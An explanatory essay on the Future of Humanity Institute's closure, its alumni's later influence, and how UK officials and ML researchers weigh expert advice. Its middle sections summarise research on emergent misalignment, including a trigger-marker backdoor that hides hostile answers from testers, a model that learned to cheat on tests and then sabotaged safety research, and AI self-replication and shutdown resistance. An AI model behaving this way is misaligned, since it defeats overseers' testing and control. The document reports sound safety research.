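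A deeper disagreement was over what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that get cited a lot", whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. A minister could be impressed by such ideas without asking about publications, but Oxford philosophers and ML researchers could not. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in the same faculty but in a more conventional academic style, was still open when FHI closed, so Oxford's philosophers could evidently accept the subject.

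Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics, and that it made serious mistakes communicating with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take its messages. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to tell the vice-chancellor that the institute needed more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the request was poorly received.

The quarrel kept FHI from doing some of the policy work it was known for. Jan Kulveit, who had led its forecasting project in the first wave of COVID-19, wanted to produce forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropist offered the money, but the expansion would have meant hiring outside software engineers, and the university found the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened. Senior staff later discussed moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford altogether,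 but they valued the university's name and none of the plans worked.

### Where the staff went

FHI had always expected people to leave. It hired researchers on two- or three-year contracts and, by Sandberg's estimate, extended about 30% of those contracts. The table lists six former members and their latest posts, according to their employers or Asterisk.

| Former member | Work at FHI | Later post | Date of information |
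|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Set up the governance programme | Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, Google DeepMind | Undated profile |
| Jade Leung | Helped to found and lead it | Vice-chair of the UK's AI Security Institute | September 2026 |
| Toby Ord | Existential risk | Senior researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Undated profile |
| Jan Leike | Technical AI safety | Anthropic, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI | November 2024 |
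| Stuart Armstrong | Technical AI safety | Co-founder of an AI safety start-up | November 2024 |
| Anders Sandberg | Long-term futures | Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research | November 2024 |

Leike is the clearest case of someone from FHI whose work changed how engineers build AI. He helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly, which companies used to turn language models into chatbots. But he was a computer scientist before he came to Oxford and did this work after he left, so it is hard to credit FHI with the method.

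### The Centre for the Governance of AI

Dafoe started the governance programme in 2017 because a technical solution to alignment might not be enough. Somebody would also have to make sure that companies and countries used it. The early work mixed politics and economics. Jeffrey Ding wrote a report in 2018 that corrected several common beliefs about China's AI industry. Cullen O'Keefe, Leung, Dafoe and others proposed a "windfall clause", by which AI companies would promise in advance to share any enormous profits with the rest of humanity.

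These subjects are easier for officials than superintelligence because governments already have people who work on China and corporate profits. Dafoe also addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. In 2021 the group left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which could then recruit while FHI could not. Dafoe remains on its board, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, and so does Ord.

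In May 2023 Dafoe, Leung and 19 others, including Bengio and Christiano, published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. They recommended that before releasing a powerful model, developers check whether it could do serious harm, for example by attacking computer networks or manipulating people, and whether it would tend to use those abilities harmfully. A model capable of serious harm might be dangerous in the hands of criminals even if it lacked that tendency.

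The British government soon took up this kind of testing, so the paper is more likely to have influenced policy than anything Bostrom told the Lords. The idea also had other sources. Christiano's research centre had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it that March, and the paper's lead author worked at DeepMind.

### Jade Leung in government

Leung helped found GovAI, where she was head of research and partnerships, and then led governance work at OpenAI (GovAI's *Jade Leung*). She also co-wrote *Future Proof* with Ord and others. In 2023 she joined the AI taskforce, which had become the AI Security Institute (AISI) by 2025. She was its chief technology officer when Keir Starmer made her his AI adviser in August 2025. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to him and to the technology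 secretary, and divided her time between Downing Street and AISI.

She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists her new positions as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. This taskforce is separate from the one she joined in 2023. Andy Burnham set it up in July 2026, soon after becoming prime minister, mainly to promote economic growth, improve public services and get more people to use AI (Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026)). At the same time, his government moved responsibility for AISI to the centre of Whitehall.

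Leung had access that no FHI witness ever had, because she worked inside government day to day. MPs could hear evidence from Bostrom or Cohen and then move on to other business. The Cabinet Office also credits her with a leading role in establishing AISI and building its research programme, which is influence as well as access, although the credit comes from a press release about a departure, and these tend to be generous.

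The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, roughly 250 times the cost of the AI unit that Ord proposed in 2021. Its staff test whether models can copy themselves to other computers without permission, which was part of the story that Metcalfe had dismissed when Cohen told it to MPs a few years earlier.

Burnham adopted much of the same concern. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. That is close to the process Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*, but Burnham said he had formed his view from talking to AISI and the heads of AI companies. By then his own officials had test results to support the warning, so he did not need a philosopher to make it.

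It is harder to say what ML researchers think of Leung, who is not known for experiments of her own. AISI hired many of them, which would have been difficult if they had thought it was badly run. But they may have come to work with its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, who between them had led teams at leading laboratories and at Oxford.

### Owain Evans and emergent misalignment

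Evans, by contrast, set up Truthful AI, a small non-profit in Berkeley, after FHI and continued to run experiments on language models, as he had with the TruthfulQA benchmark. In February 2025 he, Jan Betley and six colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which surprised many people who work on these models.

The researchers took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, and trained it further on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about politics, people or AI. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world or what someone might try if they were bored.

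On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of the answers were clearly harmful or hostile. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended dangerous things to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. This rate better reflects how the model usually behaved, because the researchers had picked the eight questions partly for the interesting answers they produced. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave harmful or hostile answers to the selected questions about 5% of the time.

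Betley, Evans and colleagues then looked for the cause. Training on the same number of examples of secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the flawed code when the user in each example said they needed it for a computer security class. The code was just as bad in that version, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. So the model seems to have learned something from the examples about what sort of assistant it was supposed to be, and to have applied it far outside programming.

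In another version, the training data included flawed code only when the request contained a particular marker. The trained model then gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have found almost nothing wrong. The result differed from Bostrom's treacherous turn because the model had no plan and the researchers had put the marker there themselves, but it gave engineers an easy way to study the problem that worried him.

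These findings support only limited conclusions, because the researchers deliberately trained the model on bad examples and mostly measured its answers rather than its actions. A model that talks about enslaving humanity in 6% of its answers is alarming to a customer, but it may have no ability or settled intention to do it.

The paper appeared at ICML in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. Other researchers had started building on it well before then. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, including from much smaller models, which made the effect easier to study without a large budget. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside affected models that was linked to villainous characters in their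 training text. They could restore good behaviour with a few hundred more examples of good answers.

In November 2025 a team at Anthropic reported a related effect that is more worrying in practice. Their model learned to cheat on programming tests during training, then began to misbehave in other ways, including by sabotaging AI safety research. The team had given the model documents describing how to cheat, but they had not trained it to be hostile.

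Researchers took up this work because anyone with access to a model could repeat the main experiment in a day or so, and the result was odd enough to make them want to. Their interest had little to do with FHI and did not require an opinion about superintelligence. Evans's connection to officials was less direct than Leung's, but one of his co-authors, Martín Soto, was at AISI, so UK government researchers were involved in the work from the start.

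### Toby Ord on the cost of better models

Ord now works at the Oxford Martin School and has advised the UN, the World Health Organization, the OECD and the UK Prime Minister's Office (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Dr Toby Ord*). In 2025 and 2026 he wrote a series of essays about whether AI companies can keep improving their models by spending more on computing power. Engineers have their own opinions and data on this question, unlike on the value of the far future.

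Companies can spend the money in three places. They can use more computing power in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. They can use more in the reinforcement learning that follows. Or they can let the finished model think for longer each time someone uses it, which engineers call inference. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, Ord compared the last two using charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first "reasoning" model, on a school mathematics competition. His calculation goes roughly like this:

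- Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to about 80%.
- Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%, or a little over half as much.
- Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many factors of ten. Matching a 100-fold (10²) increase in thinking takes a 10,000-fold (10⁴) increase in training.
- Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times as much thinking is worth about 100 times as much pre-training, which was roughly the step from one generation of GPT models to the next.
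- A step of that size through reinforcement learning alone would then take 10⁶, or a million times as much.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had been spending so little on it that they could multiply the amount many times with little effect on the total cost. Ord argued that increases would stop being cheap once reinforcement learning made up a large share of training costs. Companies would then have to get most of their gains from having models think longer, which they would pay for every time someone used the model, whereas they pay for training only once.

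The argument is neat, but it depends on one company's charts for an early model on one kind of test, and a better training method could change the slope. It also doesn't imply that AI will stop improving, since companies can spend more. Burnham said in 2026 that the best models were advancing much faster than anyone expected.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, took up Ord's argument as a technical disagreement in a February 2026 piece on inference costs. The main reason to doubt that the cost will remain a burden is that the price of any given level of ability has been falling very fast. Epoch had estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Even at the slowest rate, a model that cost 1,000 times too much to run would become affordable in a little over three years.

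This is only a partial answer to Ord. Falling prices make what models could do last year cheap, but the newest models may still be expensive, and a country or company that wants to be ahead has to pay for them. Some of the price cuts may also be one-off savings.

The dispute matters to governments because the EU's AI Act treats the amount of computing power used in training as a sign that a model may be dangerous. In an early 2025 essay, Ord pointed out that this kind of threshold could miss a model's ability if much of it comes from longer reasoning after training. An official and an engineer could both use that point without accepting his 1 in 10 estimate of existential catastrophe from AI.

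Epoch's reply is good evidence that people who study AI closely thought Ord's numbers were worth arguing about. However, Epoch is not a neutral judge of whether ML researchers in general respect him, because it has received money from Open Philanthropy, as FHI did, and many of its readers already worry about advanced AI.

### Bostrom since the closure

Bostrom published *Deep Utopia* in March 2024, just before FHI closed. It is about what people would do if superintelligence went well and machines could do everything better than humans. Some readers thought this meant he had become more optimistic, but he told Asterisk that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking. He had written about the dangers first because they seemed more urgent.

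He has since written shorter pieces, including a 2025 paper proposing that private companies develop general AI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, so that more countries would benefit and have some say. He thought this might work better than a secret national project or a new international laboratory. The proposal is specific enough for a finance ministry to discuss.

His 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is more startling. In it he counts only people who are alive now, all of whom will die eventually if nothing changes. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence which cured ageing would give them 1,400. Gambling on it would raise their expected lifespan as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below

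1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Bostrom does not think this settles the matter, and he also considers how safety research might make a delay worthwhile. In many of his models, the best plan is to move fast until superintelligence is nearly ready and then pause briefly. The calculation leaves out future generations, who had been central to his case for caution. A minister who had learned from FHI to put avoiding extinction above almost everything else might reasonably wonder which of Bostrom's positions to accept.

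Neither paper appears to have led to a law or a committee recommendation, and neither contains an experiment that ML researchers could build on. Politicians have still wanted to meet him. Sandberg's history includes a 2024 photograph of him talking to Dragoș Tudorache, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. The main negotiations over the Act had ended in December 2023, so the photograph shows at most that he had access to a policymaker.

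Other people have had more success than Bostrom with one of his later interests, digital minds. He had raised the subject with parliamentarians in 2018, and in its last years FHI had a small programme on it led by the philosopher Robert Long. In 2023 Long, Patrick Butlin and 17 others, including Bengio, published a method of checking for consciousness in AI. They worked out which features each leading scientific theory of consciousness would require of a computer system, then looked for those features in existing models. They concluded that no current system was a strong candidate but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one. Engineers could argue with this list of features in a way they could not argue with Bostrom's comparison between a machine and a laboratory mouse. In 2025 Anthropic published the findings of a welfare assessment of one of its models by Eleos AI, a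 group that Long had co-founded.

### What the successful ones did differently

Very few people from FHI have real standing with both policymakers and machine learning researchers. Leung has it with ministers and Evans with researchers, but each has only indirect standing with the other group. Dafoe and Ord come closest to having both, though neither is as famous as Bostrom was in 2015.

Most obviously, former institute members broke the argument into smaller pieces. Dafoe and Leung asked which tests a company should run before releasing a model, and Ord asked how much a better model would cost. Someone could agree with them on these questions and still think the paperclip story was silly. Bostrom usually needed his audience to accept several steps at once, the first of which was about machines that did not exist.

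They also worked more closely with people who had the expertise they lacked. Dafoe, who trained in political science, joined a laboratory and wrote with its engineers. Leung worked at OpenAI before joining Whitehall, so she could tell officials how a developer made decisions. Evans had worked with people at other institutions since his time at FHI. Bostrom also had many collaborators, but his best-known work was a single-author book.

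Timing may explain as much as method. Leung entered government a year after ChatGPT came out, when ministers badly wanted people who understood AI companies. No post like hers had existed in 2017. Evans could not have run his experiment on the language models of 2014, because they could not write working code or answer questions about ruling the world. Bostrom had to make his case before such posts or models existed, and it is hard to know whether people would have listened to a more cautious or more technical writer.

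## What officials and machine learning researchers look for in an expert

Six episodes from the life of one institute are weak evidence of how officials and machine learning researchers treat experts in general. Studies of the two audiences help, partly because most of the people who conducted them had no stake in FHI's reputation. None of the studies reports a question about FHI, and they say little about philosophers, so they can make an explanation of the contrast more or less plausible but cannot prove it.

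### What civil servants want from academics

In March 2014, four months before *Superintelligence* came out, *Sir Humphrey and the professors* (Talbot and Talbot, 2014) surveyed all of Britain's senior civil service about how it used academic work. Of the 4,312 people invited, 340 (8%) gave usable replies. Talbot and Talbot saw no obvious self-selection bias, since many answers were unenthusiastic. But this shows only that some sceptics replied, and officials who never think about academics were probably the least likely to answer a survey about them.

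The respondents liked research that someone had already summarised. They most often got it from research reports (79%), followed by newspapers and weekly magazines (61%). Surprisingly, 55% said they read academic journals. Respondents valued an academic's general expertise at least as much as any specific piece of research, and the preference for expertise was stronger in areas including defence, health and the Cabinet Office. This suited FHI. An official worried about pandemics may have a different question next month, and someone who knows the whole subject is more useful than someone who has written one good paper.

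Personal contact mattered too. Half the respondents found research through people they already knew, and 30% approached academics they did not know. Only 11% went back to their old tutors, so Oxford graduates in Whitehall were not just contacting their old university. A researcher who had already helped one department therefore had an advantage, and Ord's long list of official clients is consistent with this.

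Philosophy itself had little appeal. The disciplines that respondents most often called useful were public policy (63%), economics (60%) and public administration (54%). While 88% thought the sciences had at least some impact on policy, and the same share thought so of the social sciences, only 47% thought so of the humanities. Respondents also found theoretical analysis less useful than case studies or quantitative research, and complained about jargon. One wrote that "Academic speak is a barrier not a bridge". If these officials were typical, FHI's philosophers were heard despite their discipline, and Ord was wise to give staff numbers and salaries to the government.

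Oxford's name carried some weight. When Talbot and Talbot asked which universities were most important, 16 people put Oxford first, 12 put Cambridge first, and 26 chose one of the big London colleges. Those who chose Oxford were under 5% of everyone who took the survey, though many people seem to have skipped the question. Respondents commented that the research mattered more than the institution. They may have meant it, but few people would admit to judging research by the university it came from.

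Senior civil servants did not use academic research very often. Brecknell (2014), in *Nearly half of senior civil servants failing to use academic research*, reported that 36% of respondents used it a few times a month and another 36% a few times a year. The headline relies on the 41% who "rarely or never" used it, which must include most of those who used it a few times a year. The headline is therefore too harsh, but even a typical official in this sample might look at academic work less than once a week.

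### What MPs and their staff want

For *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017), Kenny, Rose and colleagues worked with the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs MPs and peers on research, and watched committees at work, including in some private meetings. They surveyed or interviewed 157 people. They interviewed peers but could not survey them because of a change of leadership in the House of Lords, so their rankings leave out the House whose committee questioned Bostrom about AI.

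In the survey, 88 people ranked the factors that help them decide whether to read or use a piece of research. Overall, they ranked the credibility of the source first and the relevance of the research second. The table gives the ranks for three factors.

| Factor | MPs (22) | MPs' staff (20) | Parliament's staff (46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the source | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| Presentation | 7th | 2nd | 4th |
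| Credibility of the methods | 10th | 5th | 3rd |

Every group gave more weight to the source of research than to its methods, and for MPs the difference was large. This priority is nearly the opposite of blind review at an ML conference. The MPs' reliance on the source is partly understandable. None of the 11 who answered a question about time said they had enough to find and use research, and only six of 11 felt confident that they could tell good research from bad. One committee staff member recalled facing an intimidatingly learned witness and thinking "please keep it simple for me".

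MPs also liked numbers. Eleven of 12 said statistics were among the kinds of research they used most, and only three chose expert opinion. One MP told the researchers that committee members could be "bowled over" by figures whose origins were unclear. This may have helped Ord. His 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI was, as he said himself, an expert's opinion expressed as a number, but a busy reader could easily take it for a statistic. A machine learning researcher would be more likely to ask how he worked it out.

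Timing can matter more than quality. Research that arrives early in an inquiry can affect which questions the committee asks, but staff said that it seldom had much influence once the written evidence was in. In 2017, FHI's submission arrived in time for Viscount Ridley to quote it at the Lords AI committee's first hearing. But much of the work on a report happens without witnesses present. One MP told Kenny and colleagues that the most important meeting is the one where members tell their staff what to put in the draft, and that someone who had missed most of the hearings could still attend it and change the report.

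Committees also appoint specialist advisers, and in an earlier review about 70% of them had an academic background. One MP called them the main way research reached his committee. The Lords AI committee's adviser was Mateja Jamnik, a computer scientist at Cambridge. She could help the peers interpret the evidence throughout the inquiry, while Bostrom spoke at a single hearing.

Competition to give evidence at these hearings is stiff. In *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*, Geddes (2018) counted 3,225 witnesses at 1,238 Commons hearings in the 2013–14 session, of whom only 260 came from higher education. Oxford supplied 24 of those 260, second to University College London with 26 and ahead of Cambridge with 10. That was about 9% of the academic witnesses but less than 1% of all witnesses.

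Prestige and geography could both help explain Oxford's high rank. About 60% of the academic witnesses came from universities in London or the south of England, and committees often need people at short notice. Geddes also found that staff prefer witnesses who are used to Westminster and good at giving evidence, because they need hearings to run smoothly. This preference alone can lead to more invitations for someone who has already appeared before a committee.

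PSA Parliaments' *What does evidence mean to MPs and officials* (2020) says that people often see hearings as a "theatrical performance". A member of committee staff told Geddes that MPs take in evidence much better from someone "glib, persuasive, authoritative" than from "a dusty old man". In his later interviews, MPs and officials wanted witnesses to be brief, confident and well prepared, to offer solutions, and to admit when they did not know the answer. One committee chair liked sessions "that keep you awake" (Geddes). Bostrom's answer about selling health data and Wooldridge's story of the exploding drone both met most of these standards. MPs can learn a good deal by questioning a witness, but they might still favour a fluent witness with a bad argument over a dull one with a good argument.

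Committees have political reasons for hearing people they may not believe. Their members come from different parties, and Geddes found that committee staff care a great deal about political balance when they choose witnesses. UWE Bristol's *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* reports that some researchers who work for Parliament deal with doubts about academic work in a similar way, by setting different viewpoints side by side. This can give an outlying opinion as much space as the established one. FHI may have benefited from this when most AI researchers thought its worries far-fetched.

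### What machine learning researchers trust

The evidence about ML researchers is less direct. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey emailed to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In September and October 2019, 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of it. Three of the six team members, including Dafoe, worked at FHI, so the survey is not independent evidence, unlike the studies of Parliament.

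Zhang and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate how much they trusted each to act in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and international research organisations scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while a sample of the American public had given the UN 1.06. Researchers working in the United States trusted the US military less than the public did, giving it 0.73 compared with the public's 1.56. Governments generally scored low. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than other companies.

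So Bostrom's appearance at the UN probably didn't hurt his standing with these researchers, but friends in a defence ministry might have. The result doesn't show much more than that, because the question was about good intentions, and a researcher could trust the UN's intentions without considering it an expert on neural networks.

Other answers suggest that the field did not resent all outside interference. About 68% thought AI safety, broadly defined, should have a higher priority, and 59% supported reviewing work before publication if it had some chance of doing harm. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Zhang's team asked these questions the year OpenAI provoked a row by withholding GPT-2, and the answers suggest that OpenAI's angriest critics did not speak for everyone. Even so, these researchers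 placed less importance than the public did on making sure that AI is "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values".

Researchers' papers also show what they value. Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and four colleagues analysed 100 of the most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML (Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022)). According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), an early version of the study found that 87% of the papers appealed to performance, meaning how well a method works. Building on earlier work was the next most common value, and efficiency, novelty and the ability to generalise to new data were also common.

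Birhane took this further in her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), where she argues that values such as accuracy and efficiency are not politically neutral, though they look purely technical. She compares them with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's list of what scientists want from a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Bostrom's argument about superintelligence is broad in scope and fairly simple. But nobody could measure its accuracy in 2014, and a researcher looking for a method to improve would have found little to build on.

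To accept the warning about existential risk, researchers also had to see performance, the thing they valued most, as the source of the danger. If performance is what makes a paper good, a warning that it may one day kill everyone is hard to fit into the usual discussion. However, the 100 papers are the field's greatest successes, and people write papers to get past reviewers. The researchers may have had private worries that did not fit in an eight-page conference paper.

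Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022 to find out what they privately thought. Gates presented two of the main arguments about advanced AI, that developers might fail to give it the right goals and that it might then resist being switched off. The researchers were split on whether the arguments were sound. Some of those who disagreed with them thought that developers would solve the problem in the ordinary course of their work, or that testing would catch it before release. Relying on testing is natural for people whose job is to test things, but Bostrom challenged that assumption with his argument about a treacherous turn.

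Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that many had never encountered Bostrom's full argument. More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's term for the idea that very different machines would share some aims. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Reading more might not make them worry, because people who find a subject silly tend not to read about it. But the survey is evidence against the idea that researchers as a group had studied Bostrom's case carefully and rejected it.

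By then, support for rules on AI extended beyond philosophers. In a survey of American AI experts that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, a little over half worried that the government would do too little to regulate the technology, and about as many had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate well. Pew's experts came from many occupations and were not all people who build models. Researchers who shared these concerns might welcome someone who brought technical knowledge to government, but be less impressed by someone the government had merely invited.

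### Five explanations of the contrast

There are at least five plausible reasons why officials listened to FHI more than machine learning researchers did, and each has consequences we can check.

- Officials wanted a synthesis across many risks, and researchers wanted results they could test. FHI should then have done best with officials when it gave broad advice, and with researchers when it ran experiments or proved theorems.
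- An Oxford title counted with officials but not with researchers. People should then have lost access to government when they left Oxford.
- The warnings cost officials nothing, while researchers saw a threat to their field. Each audience should then have cooled when FHI asked it to give something up.
- Officials listened to many people and committed themselves to little. Invitations should then have been common and changes in policy rare.
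- Researchers had better reasons for doubt. Their objections should then have held up well, and those who knew the argument best should have been the most sceptical.

The table compares these predictions with the six cases. "No test" means that the case has little bearing on the prediction.

| Case | Synthesis or tests | Oxford title | Cost of the warning | Hearing without commitment | Better reasons for doubt |
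|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* and its critics | Partly fits | Partly fits | Partly fits | No test | Partly fits |
| Lords AI committee | Partly fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits | Partly fits |
| Advice on extreme risks | Fits | Fits | Fits | Partly fits | No test |
| Papers and surveys for researchers | Fits | Partly fits | Partly fits | No test | Partly fits |
| The 2023 turn | Does not fit | Partly fits | Partly fits | Does not fit | Partly fits |
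| Former members | Partly fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Partly fits |

Someone else could reasonably disagree with several of these verdicts. The studies of officials are British and mostly from 2014 to 2017, while the machine learning researchers worked in many countries and answered questions later. Some of the apparent difference between the audiences could therefore be due to where or when they were studied.

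#### Synthesis and tests

This explanation has the best support from outside FHI. Whitehall officials said they valued general expertise, while researchers justify their work in ML papers by its performance more than by anything else. The explanation also accounts for FHI's best results before 2023, which were Ord's advice to officials on extreme risks and the technical papers for researchers.

Officials, like machine learning researchers, evidently liked testable results when they could get them, and 76% of the Talbots' respondents had said they liked quantitative research. In 2023, the British government responded to ChatGPT by hiring machine learning researchers to find out what the models could do, rather than by asking for a better synthesis. The AI Security Institute now exists largely to run tests. There were no testable results about superintelligence in 2014, so a good synthesis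 was the best thing available.

The other half of the explanation is also too simple. Russell took the danger seriously years before anyone could demonstrate it, and Lawrence wrote a long reply to Bostrom that contained no experiment. Some leading researchers were willing to argue. Most of the others may have had no strong objection to Bostrom's case but no use for it in their own work.

#### The Oxford title

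Oxford's name is a reasonable explanation of how FHI gained access to policymakers. Parliament's staff put the credibility of the source first, and Boris Johnson told the UN that Ord was an Oxford philosopher. But an Oxford affiliation could not settle a disagreement between experts. Wooldridge was also an Oxford professor, so the Lords committee had Oxford academics on both sides of the question of general AI, and it sided with Wooldridge, the computer scientist.

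Leung, a former member of FHI, gained far more access to ministers after she had left Oxford and worked at OpenAI. By then, the government valued experience at a leading AI company more than an Oxford affiliation. FHI had less and less to do with policy, though it remained at Oxford until it closed.

Famous names can sway machine learning researchers too, despite the rules of blind review. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested this at a 2017 computer science conference on web search and data mining, where two reviewers of each paper could see who had written it and two could not. Those who could see the names were more likely to recommend papers by well-known authors or from leading universities and companies. FHI's technical staff often published with people at DeepMind and OpenAI, and the names of those companies may have given the staff credibility with researchers, as Oxford's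 name did with officials.

#### The cost of the warning

The idea that people reject warnings that would demand a lot of them is partly true. The Cabinet Office adopted the cheaper parts of Ord's plan and left out the independent institute and the unit for AI. Researchers raised few objections to a theorem about off switches, which required nothing of them, but many complained when OpenAI withheld a model.

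People's interests probably affected how far they were willing to act on a warning more than whether they believed it. The peers on the Lords AI committee could have expressed concern about superintelligence in 2018 at no expense, but they declined to. Five years later, ministers were willing to fund a taskforce. Among researchers, Zhang and colleagues found majority support for more safety work and for review before publication, even though both would take up the field's time or limit its freedom.

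#### Hearing without commitment

This explanation fits events very well until about 2021. The Lords AI committee and Walport both listened to FHI and then set its main worry aside. Even persuading a committee might not have been enough. Geddes cites a study of seven committees between 1997 and 2010 in which the government accepted 55% of their recommendations for small changes but only 14% of those for large ones. Almost any recommendation that followed from Bostrom's argument would have called for a large change.

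If that is right, officials only listened to the ideas that machine learning researchers rejected, and did not accept them. Listening is part of an official's job, but machine learning researchers are not paid to attend talks on extinction. The difference between the two audiences would then be mostly one of manners and duties.

It does not explain why the government later committed itself by setting up a permanent institute and bringing Leung into Downing Street. The National AI Strategy of 2021 was an intermediate case, since ministers adopted the concern about non-aligned AI but promised little beyond assessing it.

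#### Better reasons for doubt

Some of the researchers' objections were good. Lawrence was right about the importance of data, and Wooldridge was right in 2017 that each success so far had been in a narrow task. People who build AI systems know the systems' current limits, which outsiders easily underestimate. An official who knew these limits might have been less interested in FHI.

Their forecasts were less impressive. Wooldridge's "not in sight" now looks wrong, and Beckstead and Ord had already warned the government not to treat AI researchers as expert forecasters. Knowing the argument did not reliably make people sceptical either. Lawrence read Bostrom and disagreed, while Russell had known the arguments for years and thought the danger was real. Field's results, if anything, count against the prediction.

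This explanation is the hardest to judge because it depends on who was right. If a superintelligence never arrives, or turns out to be easy to control, the sceptics of 2014 will look wiser than they do now. Even then, anyone who dismissed the warning without reading it would have been right only by luck. A researcher could also have had a good reason to ignore the subject, such as not knowing how to begin working on it, without having any reason to think the warning false.

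#### Where the contrast breaks down

FHI's reception in the 2018 Lords report, like researchers' welcome of its technical papers, depended on what FHI could offer on the subject at the time, and not just on who was listening. Neither case fits an account in which officials were credulous and researchers hard-headed.

Surveys are a poor way to measure how much an author's name matters, because people describe the standards they think they ought to have. A fairer test would be to give MPs, officials and ML researchers the same short argument about AI risk. Within each group, some people chosen at random would be told that a philosopher wrote it and the rest that an engineer did, and their opinions of it would then be compared. Tomkins and colleagues ran a similar experiment with conference reviewers, but nobody appears to have tried it with the two audiences FHI wanted to persuade.
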